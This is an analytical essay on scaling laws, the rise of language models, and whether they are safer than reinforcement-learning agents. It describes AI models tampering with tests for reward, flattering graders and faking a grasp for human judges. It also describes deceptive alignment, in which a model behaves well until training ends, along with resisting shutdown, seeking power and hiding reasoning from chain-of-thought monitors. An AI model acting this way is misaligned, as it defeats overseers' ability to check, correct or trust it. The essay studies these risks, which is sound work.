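In December 2017 a team at the Chinese company Baidu measured how much networks improve with more data. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger slices of the same data for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and adjusted the size of the network to each slice. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time. In all four areas, once there was enough data for the network to do better than guess, the error followed a power law,

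ε(m) = α m^β,

where m is the amount of training data, α is a constant and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line.

For models that predict words, β was about −0.066. At that rate, ten times as much text cuts the error by about 14%, and halving the error takes nearly 40,000 times as much. Quite different network designs had almost the same slope, and a better design lowered the whole line without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues concluded that gathering more data and enlarging the model would probably bring predictable gains, while better designs depended on "unreliable epiphany".

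Earlier studies, one as far back as 2001, had found power laws in single areas. The Baidu paper made the pattern look general. This gave companies a reason to spend money on scale, since they could estimate what they would get for it. The estimates were still rough. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) points out that none of this early work could predict a particular model's error in advance.

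The paper makes image recognition look like a better bet than language. In image recognition, β for the main error measure was about −0.31, so roughly ten times the data halved the error. Language models had the flattest lines of the four, and Hestness and colleagues warned that these models would need far more data to improve much. OpenAI's GPT-3, published in 2020, had several hundred times as much text as the largest slice in the Baidu experiment. On the 2017 line, that much extra data lowers the error by about a third. Nobody could have worked out from the line that a drop of this size would take a program from writing passable sentences to translating, doing arithmetic and writing working code.

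### The transformer and the models of 2018

The transformer, which a team at Google designed for translation, appeared in June 2017, between the two papers. A recurrent network has to read a passage in order, but a transformer can process every position in a training passage at once, so it trains much faster on modern chips.

In 2018 researchers turned text prediction into a standard first step for almost any language task. In January Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder presented ULMFiT, a recurrent model pretrained on Wikipedia. With 100 labelled examples, it could match a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many. In February ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, set records on six tasks. In June OpenAI's GPT-1, a transformer trained on about 7,000 unpublished books, set records on nine of twelve tasks. In October Google's BERT, which learned by filling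 in missing words instead of predicting the next one, set records on eleven tasks.

Ruder wrote that July that every language researcher would soon be using pretrained language models. He was right within months, but he was predicting a better tool for people who work on language. Researchers still trained each of these models separately for every task, and none of the four could do much with a plain request in English.

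### What researchers forecast

Before most of this work appeared, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, had asked the field for dates. In May and June 2016 they contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people, about a fifth, replied. The researchers estimated when AI would become able to do each of 32 tasks. These are the years by which the combined answers gave an even chance:

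| Task | Even chance by |
|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 |
| Beat the best human players at StarCraft II | 2022 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 |
| Outscore professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 |
| Write a history essay that earns a high grade at high school | 2026 |
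| Write a New York Times best-seller | 2049 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 |
| Prove new theorems good enough for top journals | 2059 |

Respondents expected machines to learn to write school essays, and chatbots were writing decent ones by the end of 2022, only three or four years ahead of the forecast. The forecast for mathematics was further off. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its language models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best student scored 90. Respondents also expected robots to fold laundry four years before machines could write essays, but in 2022 no robot could do this adequately.

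Grace and colleagues asked about each task separately, and only a few dozen respondents considered each one. They didn't ask which method would succeed, so the survey doesn't show whether people expected it to be reinforcement learning. But a researcher who thought one kind of training would soon produce essays, code and competition mathematics together would hardly have spread the three forecasts over 25 years.

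*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late-2019 survey in which some of the 2016 respondents moved several of their near-term dates earlier. Researchers new to the survey gave much the same answers about advanced AI as the 2016 group had, although GPT-2 had by then been public for most of a year.

The best-known forecast on the other side is Yann LeCun's 2016 comparison of intelligence to a cake, with reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. His reason was that, by his estimate, an agent learning from reward gets a few bits of feedback now and then, whereas a system that predicts missing parts of its input gets millions of bits from each example. He was right that AI systems would learn mostly by prediction, and he said so when companies were competing to build game environments. However, his main example was predicting video, and he has argued for years that predicting text will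 not lead to human-level AI.

### Why so few people drew the conclusion

In the months after GPT-3 appeared, the pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern (2020) wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the best-known account of what the field had missed. The hypothesis is that simple neural networks become intelligent if they are large enough and learn from enough varied data.

In his argument for pretraining, Gwern explains why a small drop in error can matter so much. A network that predicts text first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words go together, and its error falls quickly. The remaining errors involve rare and hard cases, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt. Gwern estimates that a model that matched pronouns to women's names correctly would beat one that guessed at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. Reasoning and common sense reduce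 the error even less, so a network will learn them last, and the improvement will barely show on a graph of its error.

He admits that this argument never convinced him before GPT-3. It seemed like a magic trick, because computer scientists know many methods that would produce intelligence in theory but need a computer bigger than the universe. He thought learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or the network might go on memorising facts forever. In 2011, Ronan Collobert and colleagues had asked whether a model could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" from the last 0.2 bits per character that separated people from simple counting programs. They doubted it and trained their own network with a different objective.

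The other obstacle was money, or the willingness to spend it. Gwern cites estimates that training GPT-3 took only about twice as much computing as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. In terms of computing power, DeepMind could therefore have trained something close to GPT-3 several years earlier. But by his account, DeepMind believed that AGI would require finding the right algorithms one at a time, with the brain as a guide. OpenAI could not outspend DeepMind on that approach, so it had less to lose by betting on size. Few others followed, even after GPT-3's results were published. In his 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls that most people were at first disappointed by the GPT-3 paper.

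Gwern also claims, too generously, that all of this was "easily predicted" by anyone who listened to the right people. He names the roboticist Hans Moravec, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei, but he chose these names after GPT-3 had worked, and he says he had been highly sceptical of such people since 2004. The five had mostly predicted that more computing power would make neural networks intelligent. That forecast fits reinforcement learning too, and Legg's own company, DeepMind, put its computing power into games. When Gwern asks whether anyone had predicted in numbers where these abilities would appear, he answers "Not that I know of".

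Amodei's case rests on his own memory. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he had held the same view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he remembers it, he argued that clever methods hardly matter and listed about seven things that do, including the amount of computing power, the amount and variety of data, and a training goal that keeps working at any scale. The date is uncertain because he also said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, and GPT-1 came out in June 2018. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he dated the recognition of scaling to 2019 and 2020, which is compatible with the interview if he had the idea first and the evidence later. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, takes the view that he is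 not rewriting history.

Even if the early date is right, the document "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular", he told Patel. It covered both prediction and reinforcement learning, and was written while OpenAI was scaling up its Dota agents. He also said that when he first saw language models scale, in 2019, he thought the idea had about a 50% chance of being right.

### Who forecast what

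Several people partly foresaw that learning to predict text would produce general skill. Mahoney and Hutter had the principle by 2006 but no idea how large a model it would take. In 2011, Sutskever and his co-authors had the method and guessed that size might be enough. By the end of 2017, a reader of the OpenAI and Baidu papers had good reason to expect that larger language models would learn more concepts. I think this was a reasonable bet but not an obvious one, because the same papers also contain the flat slope and the failure on captions.

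Nobody seems to have written before GPT-2's release in February 2019 that text prediction would produce general skill before reinforcement learning did. LeCun came closest when he ranked predictive learning above reinforcement learning, but he had video in mind. OpenAI, which had more evidence than anyone, was still pursuing both approaches, and it was its Dota agents that played in front of arena crowds.

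The sentiment neuron showed, on a small scale, that people could steer a language model's output by adjusting something inside it. Radford and his colleagues presented this as a curiosity about text generation and drew no lesson for AI safety. Some safety researchers had considered AI that imitates people. In a 2015 essay, *Against Mimicry*, Paul Christiano described a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He thought such a system looked safe, but he argued against relying on it. He did not suggest that companies would soon build something similar by training a network on the web, or that they would do so because it was the easiest way to make a capable system.

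## Which features of language models are counted as good luck?

In 2023 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said that a few years earlier he had thought developers would probably train agents in something like Universe, OpenAI's collection of games and websites. Such agents might have become very clever without learning much about language, morality or what people care about. Language models, by contrast, already knew a great deal about all three, he said, and developers could change their behaviour with fairly little data.

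In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that agents built around a language model are easier to instruct and monitor than agents that learn from reward. In 2024, the writer Justis Mills called language models relatively safe because they need human text, have a decent grasp of human values and work by playing human roles. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* also cites language models' need for scarce computing power. A feature supports the luck claim only if the agents people had expected would have lacked it, which is not true of some of these.

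### Human concepts come first

Pretraining minimises −Σ log π₀(xₖ | x₁ … xₖ₋₁), where xₖ is the kth piece of a text and π₀ is the base model. The formula has no term for values, but a model cannot predict what people will say after a friend breaks a promise unless it has some grasp of promises and how people feel when they are broken. It learns these concepts because they reduce its errors, which is also why OpenAI's review-predicting network learned about sentiment.

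According to *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*, models learn all this long before they are capable enough to take over. Developers therefore don't have to define good behaviour formally. They can make good examples more probable and rely on the network to generalise from them.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, needed surprisingly few examples to learn to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to another 33,000. Evaluators then preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the base model, 85% of the time, and contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. Nobody could teach a network to follow instructions from scratch with so few examples, but they were enough here because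 GPT-3 had already learned most of what they were meant to teach.

This is evidence about helpfulness more than about values in general. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite a case in which InstructGPT explained how to steal without getting caught. The model had learned a pattern close to, but not the same as, the one OpenAI wanted. There is a separate dispute over whether a system that knows what people value will act on that knowledge.

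Human writing is also full of flattery, lying and revenge, and a base model learns to imitate them. Which of these habits remain depends on later training.

### What further training does to the base model

Multiplying the probabilities of the successive pieces of an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. So for any prompt x, the base model assigns a probability π₀(y|x) to every possible answer y. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied RLHF to GPT-2 by looking for the policy π that maximises

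E[r(x, y)] − β D(π‖π₀), where D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here r is the score from the reward model, and E is its average over the new model's answers. D, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the new one favours answers that the base model would rarely give. The number β sets how heavily this drift is penalized. (It is unrelated to the exponent in the Hestness curves.) *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same objective covers reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program, rather than a reward model, supplies r. InstructGPT measured drift from a model already trained on demonstrations, so π₀ need not be the raw base model.

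The best policy for this objective has a simple form. For a fixed prompt, giving answer y slightly more probability changes the objective at the rate

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β.

At the best policy this rate must be equal for all answers. If it were not, moving some probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would increase the total. So r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is a constant, and solving for π gives

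π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (*EXACT* (2026) has the full algebra.) In words, the best policy takes the base model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by exp(reward/β).

Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests. Honest work earns a reward of 1. The model can also tamper with the tests, which earns 2 because some tests are faulty and no honest program passes them. The base model, which imitates human programmers, tampers once in a thousand attempts. Under the best policy, the ratio of tampering to honest work is (0.001/0.999) × exp(1/β), where the 1 in the exponent is the difference between the two rewards.

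| Ratio of hacks to honest work | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model hacks once in a thousand attempts | 0.003 | 22 |
| Hacking and honest work start out equally likely | 2.7 | about 22,000 |

With β at 1, a model that began by imitating people hacks in fewer than 0.3% of its answers, even though hacking earns twice the reward. Without that starting point, it would hack in nearly three-quarters of them. With β at 0.1, even the model that began by imitating people hacks about 96% of the time.

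A base model that hacks only once in a thousand attempts also gives less protection than it seems to. Hacking becomes the more common answer once β falls below about 0.145. If the base model hacked once in a million attempts instead, the threshold would fall only to about 0.072. Halving β or doubling the difference in reward therefore cancels the effect of making the hack a thousand times rarer at the start.

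Equal starting odds are a crude stand-in for an agent like AlphaZero. An agent that starts by acting at random is unlikely to stumble on either an elaborate way of cheating or honest success, and what matters is which it finds first. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game, which gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Circling may be easier to discover for an agent that starts with no information about racing, so the starting odds can favour the hack.

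OpenAI tried several penalty strengths (β) for InstructGPT and found that 0 and 2 both did poorly, while values around 0.01 to 0.02 did best. These values don't translate directly into the example, because each system scales its rewards differently and real training only approximates the best policy. Some developers have dropped the penalty altogether when training models for long reasoning on checkable tasks. *DAPO* (2025), which describes one such training method, explains that a reasoning model may need to move far from where it started. The method also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other, because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking.

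In the *APO* (2025) experiments, models that handle images and text did better on a reasoning test at most stages when trained without the penalty, but they forgot earlier knowledge and did worse on general tests.

When β is zero, the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) note that this would happen even with a perfect reward, and the model would lose all its variety. They treat the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it, and they credit the success of RLHF mainly to the KL penalty.

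The base model still matters without a penalty, because a model can learn only from attempts it makes. A hack with a probability of one in a thousand will come up often during training, but one at one in a trillion may never come up. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports that when small models were pretrained on a mixture of mathematics datasets, reinforcement learning made them settle on the format of one dataset. They performed about as well with no penalty as with the usual small one. Developers therefore can't count on reinforcement learning to amplify the parts of pretraining they like.

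Flattery is another example. Let g be 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for any other. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that under the best policy the share of flattering answers changes by Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z, where the covariance is over the base model's answers. If flattering answers tend to score well, training will produce more flattery. Ziegler and his colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they trained GPT-2 to summarise articles. The model learned to copy whole sentences, possibly because the people judging the summaries used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

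The penalty also fails against rare but enormous errors in the reward, which are the subject of *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Suppose one answer in a million exploits a fault worth 1,000 points. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time gains about 10 points on average. Its divergence from the base model is only about 0.08, so a developer monitoring the divergence would see almost no change.

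Language models start with an advantage that a game-playing agent would have lacked, but ordinary training can erode it. Researchers have to measure how much of it heavily trained models have kept.

### Goals in ordinary language

A reward function has to express a goal as a number, and people are bad at this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the example of researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded the robot for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over instead.

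The two philosophers propose language agents instead. A language agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues, with inhabitants based on GPT-3.5. Each inhabitant begins with a written life story, records what it observes, draws general conclusions from these notes and writes a plan for the next day. One of them, Sam Moore, had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day telling his neighbours about it.

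An owner who wants a language agent to stack the brick would write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos". The model can interpret this as people mean it, so flipping the brick over doesn't count. The owner can also add restrictions, such as a ban on harming people.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put numbers on the benefit. They start from an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which makes the probability that people lose control of AGI, with catastrophic results, the product of four others:

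0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10.

The four are the chances that safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, that some systems then seek power, that they succeed in disempowering humanity, and that this is a catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents make the first and third much less likely and the second somewhat less likely. If "much" means a tenfold cut and "somewhat" a halving, the total falls from 10% to 0.05%. If "much" means a halving and "somewhat" a cut of a quarter, it falls to 1.9%. The results differ by a factor of nearly 40 only because of what the philosophers choose to mean by "much" and "somewhat", so the figures illustrate their argument but add no support for it.

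They also admit that their agents could go wrong in situations far from human experience. They imagine an agent running a deep-sea mining vessel, out of contact with its owners, when it comes across an unknown intelligent species that the mining is harming. The agent might well carry on mining. They reply that a person might too, and that people could at least read the agent's plan.

When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader raised a more damaging objection. He expected developers to use reinforcement learning to turn the language model itself into an agent. The model would then have learned from reward to pursue goals over long tasks, and the written goal would no longer be the only one in the system. They replied that they were defending a different kind of system. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it does little to support the luck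 claim, which is about the systems that companies build. Developers have since done roughly what the reader expected, making increasing use of reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked.

Users can give a language model a goal in words, but they can't do this with AlphaZero, which doesn't take sentences as input. An instruction only conveys what the user wants, though, and what the model does in response depends partly on the reward used in training.

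### Reasoning that people can read

A second program can read a model's chain of thought and raise an alarm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a unique opportunity for AI safety. The paper's roughly 40 authors include Shane Legg and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere.

Part of the case for luck rests on how a transformer works. It passes each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only up the stack. To use a finished result as the starting point for more thinking, the model has to write it down and read it back in. Any sufficiently long chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text. People might still not understand that text, since a model could in principle use words as a private code. Pretraining makes this unlikely at first, because the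 model has learned to use words roughly as people do. Models also tend to write out their reasoning on problems that don't require it, though this habit is less dependable.

A model's reasoning can reveal more about its intentions than its answer does. When the reward depends only on the result, training doesn't directly penalize a model for writing down a bad intention in its reasoning. Korbak and his colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before they did it.

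They are just as clear about the weaknesses. A model can do some of its reasoning inside the network and leave it out of the text, and some harmful acts need hardly any reasoning. The readable text could also disappear in several ways:

- Reinforcement learning on results doesn't reward clear English, and in earlier experiments models drifted away from it.
- Developers may train the reasoning itself to be shorter or to look harmless, after which it may no longer reflect how the model reached its answer.
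- New designs could let a model do long reasoning in streams of numbers, with no need to write anything down.

The penalty for diverging from the base model would presumably slow the drift away from English, since π₀ assigns very low probability to text in a private code, but DAPO drops that penalty for this kind of long written reasoning.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that developers track whether a reader can follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning includes everything needed to reach the answer. A model could do well on only one of these measures, for example by writing a clear explanation that skips the decisive step.

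AlphaZero leaves a record too, since its search stores the lines of play it looked at and its estimate of each. A strong player can follow the moves, but the estimates are numbers without reasons, and nothing in the record corresponds to an intention to cheat. Readable reasoning is probably the feature on these lists that most sharply separates language models from the reinforcement-learning agents people expected, but developers could lose it through an ordinary engineering decision.

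### Knowledge before agency

AlphaZero could plan many moves ahead but had no knowledge of the world. Early language models were trained on text about nearly everything, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a language model by itself can't form new memories or carry out a long plan.

*The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* suggests that this order of events is useful because a pretrained model understands language and human values before it has strong drives of its own. Developers can therefore talk to the model while they train it, and even ask whether the training is giving it bad drives before those drives become strong. The post reports no test of this idea. Training also shapes the model's answers, so if developers reward reassuring answers, they will get them. But they can still compare what a model says with what it does, which they couldn't do with an agent that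 has no language.

The same order has a drawback, because when developers turn a language model into an agent, it already knows about computer security, persuasion and how companies train and test AI. An agent trained on Atari games could pursue goals just as persistently without knowing any of this, which would have made it harder to instruct but also much less able to deceive anyone. However, a game-playing agent with general intelligence would have had to learn about people eventually, and it would have become skilled at pursuing goals before it understood what anyone wanted from it. That order seems more dangerous, mainly because developers would have no period in which to work with a system that understands them but can't yet do much harm.

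### Scarce text and computing power

Mills's other main argument was that language models would improve more slowly than a system like AlphaZero. AlphaZero makes its own data by playing itself, so it needs only more computing power to keep improving. A language model learns from human writing, which is limited. Mills suggested that if developers were already using 5% of the usable public text, they could with effort find 20 times as much, but nowhere near 1,000 times as much. He doubted that models could fill the gap by writing their own training data, because they would repeat their own blind spots.

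Critics immediately replied that the limit applies only to pretraining. A model can keep learning afterwards from tasks that a program grades, or from word games against a copy of itself. Mills accepted that his point about human roles would weaken if such training came to dominate, but in 2024 he thought it was still a small addition to pretraining. Developers have since used much more of it, and the model in *Absolute Zero* invents its own tasks.

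RL works best where a program can check whether an answer is right, and this limited game-playing agents too. Most of the browser games in OpenAI's Universe had no working reward, and running the agent for longer could not create one. Self-play supplies unlimited data for Go because the rules determine who wins. Running a company or comforting a friend has no such rules, so a general agent that learned by trial and error would have run short of good training environments, much as language models run short of text.

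Language models' need for computing power is counted as good luck because, if progress depended mainly on clever algorithms, anyone might make the crucial discovery and nobody could predict when. Large models need so many chips that only a few companies can build the best ones, and *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* suggests that this leaves those companies more room to assign staff to alignment. One commenter on the post doubts that computing power matters quite so much, since software that gives a model tools and a memory can improve its results without much more of it.

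Even if the argument is right, it applies equally to the agents people expected before 2019. By the estimates Gwern cites, AlphaGo Zero needed about half as much computing as GPT-3 just to learn one board game, and a general agent trained the same way would surely have needed far more. The post contrasts language models with hand-written AI of the kind Yudkowsky once imagined, which might have run on modest hardware. Dependence on chips is good news compared with that, but DeepMind's agents would have depended on chips too.

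## Which classic worries would a reinforcement-learning or brain-like AGI have sharpened?

Most of the famous arguments that advanced AI might be dangerous date from between 2008 and 2019. They were about agents with goals, often agents that learn from reward. If we were lucky that language models came first, these arguments should be more alarming for a general agent trained from scratch on reward than for one that began by learning to predict human writing. Most are, but some apply equally to both, and a few dangers would have been smaller with the agent trained from scratch. Nobody has built that agent, so the evidence comes from game-playing programs, a few theorems and one researcher's account of how a brain-like learner would behave.

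### Asking for the wrong thing

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the phrase "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI achieves its goal in a way that fits what the programmers wrote but defeats their purpose. An AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. One with the goal of making them happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom expected such an AI to understand that nobody meant this but to do it anyway, because its goal would be what the programmers wrote down, and learning what they meant would not change it.

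In 2019, Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible (quoted in Thorstad, 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*). The system gives tumours to every living person because that is the fastest way to test millions of possible drugs.

For an agent trained from scratch, the reward is the only guide to what it should care about. If the reward depends on cures but not on consent, nothing in training makes the agent value consent. It may well learn that people object to experiments, but only as an obstacle to finding cures.

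Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that things could go badly wrong if developers had to write an agent's goals as simple formulas, but sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would need goals in that form. He told GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused, saying its purpose was to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is decent evidence that the model understood the request, but Bostrom had already granted that a dangerous AI would understand. The harder test is how a model behaves during a long task when a strong reward favours ignoring what people meant, and an answer to a hypothetical question can't settle that.

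Language models still have an advantage here, because they already partly represent the intended meaning and their developers can reward behaviour that fits it.

### Reward hacking in games

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a famous case of a reward that failed to produce the intended behavior. OpenAI rewarded an agent for its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in a lagoon, timing its circles to hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

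Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had listed about 60 such cases by 2020 in *Specification gaming*. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Kotaku, a games website, describes a Tetris program by the computer scientist Tom Murphy that dropped pieces at random, as fast as it could, and paused the game forever when it was about to lose. An agent also found a loophole when people judged the results. In one of the early RLHF experiments, people watched a simulated hand on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. The agent learned to fool them by holding the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp.

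Krakovna and colleagues attribute these failures to the description of the task, since the learning algorithms worked as intended. A better algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so mistakes in the reward become more harmful as agents improve. The same ability to find unexpected solutions produced AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised experts and helped it win.

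There is also a mathematical reason to expect loopholes. Let n(s, a) be the number of times that a policy can expect to take action a in state s, with later times counting for less if rewards are discounted. The policy's expected total reward is

J = Σ n(s, a) R(s, a),

which is linear in n. Suppose R is the reward the designers wrote and R* is the one they should have written. Each gives a linear function of the same numbers, and two linear functions rise and fall together everywhere only if they differ by no more than a positive scale factor and a constant. Otherwise some change in behaviour raises one while lowering the other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves the result for the set of all policies that can act at random: apart from pairs that rank all behaviour identically, two rewards are safe from this problem only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward teaches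 nothing. The theorem doesn't show that training will find the harmful change, or that the harm will be large. It also applies to any reward, whatever the agent learned beforehand.

Pretraining on human text therefore doesn't repair a faulty reward, but it changes where the search for high reward begins. In a 2016 OpenAI post, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark suggested training agents on human demonstrations. They reasoned that nearly everyone who plays a racing game tries to finish the race, so an agent that began by imitating people would too. Language models begin with human demonstrations of nearly everything people write about, though they also learn to hack rewards when later training reinforces it.

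Bostrom had worried about a more extreme problem called wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal and sets it as high as possible. For this reason, he considered reinforcement learning an unpromising way to give an AI good values. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Alexander Turner, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning, calls the argument nonsense. He points out that reward is a number that controls how strongly training adjusts the network after each action, and a network can learn from that number without wanting it. The boat went in circles because training had reinforced that behavior, so it is poor evidence that a future AI would plan to raise its own reward. It is still good evidence for the more ordinary problem that training reinforces whatever behavior happens to be rewarded.

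### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

An agent can also go wrong when the reward is exactly what its designers wanted. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is its only reward. A program constantly generates new levels so the agent can't memorise them, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end.

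For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent dodged obstacles as well as before, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Their definition separates this from ordinary incompetence. Let τ be the agent's course through a level. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the agent earns little reward in the new situation and, on average,

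p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

Here p_agt(τ) is the probability that an agent pursuing some goal would follow the course τ, averaged over possible goals, and p_dev(τ) is the probability that a program with no goal would follow it. An agent that gets stuck against a wall has failed to use its skills in the new setting, while one that runs expertly past the coin still has its skills but isn't using them to get the coin.

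Success rates can hide the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. A mouse that had always found its cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. An agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and keys were scarce during its training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it usually collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys gained it nothing.

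Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In an independent replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin at varying positions in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. However, developers can vary the coin's position only if they suspect that it matters, and in a complicated world they won't think of everything that might matter.

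Thorstad argues that these failures depend on very simple agents. He writes that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake, and that wider experience should make odd generalisations less likely. He is probably right about keys and coins, because a model that already has the concept of a coin and an instruction to get it has much more information about the goal than a network trained only on pixels. But wider experience also makes new wrong goals possible. The CoinRun agents could not have learned to please a grader, because they had no concept of one. If graders can't tell honest answers from ones that merely look honest, both get the same reward, and a model that has a concept of graders could learn either to be honest or to look honest.

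### Goals that form inside the network

Training is a search through possible networks for one that scores well. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, pointed out that the winning network might itself carry out a search, weighing possible actions by its own standard. Hubinger and his colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its standard need only have produced good scores in training, so it may differ from the reward. Their analogy is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care about food, love and status, and who use contraception.

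The most dangerous case they described is "deceptive alignment". Suppose the network has a goal that extends beyond its present training, knows that training will change it if it behaves badly, and expects training to end. Its best plan is then to behave well until training ends and pursue the goal afterwards. The developers could not tell from good behaviour during training whether they had a network of this kind.

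An agent trained from scratch on long tasks seems likely to develop internal search, because it would earn reward in unfamiliar situations by looking ahead. (AlphaZero isn't an example, since programmers wrote its search by hand.) But deceptive alignment also requires the network to represent the fact that it is in training. A language model learns about training and people from its training text, and AlphaZero has no such source. An agent trained from scratch would therefore have been safer than a language model in this respect until it learned about them too.

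In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner dismisses the case for expecting such deception from a language model after pretraining and light RLHF, but he excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act as agents. When a reader asked about training AI for a very long time on rewards for results until it learned to pursue outcomes in all sorts of circumstances, Turner answered that this "could be a very bad idea", though it wasn't obvious to him that it would end in disaster. He is one of the harshest critics of the classic arguments, but he still thinks a system trained this way would be more dangerous than a language model.

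### Seeking power

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. A robot that is switched off wins no games, so it would resist being switched off unless its designers took special care. It would also try to get more computers, because they could help it win more games. Bostrom later generalised this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources.

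Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered an agent in a world with a finite number of states and a reward for each. Shuffling the rewards among the states produces a family of reward functions. If the world has certain symmetries, the best policy for at least half of the reward functions in every such family keeps the agent's options open and avoids being shut down.

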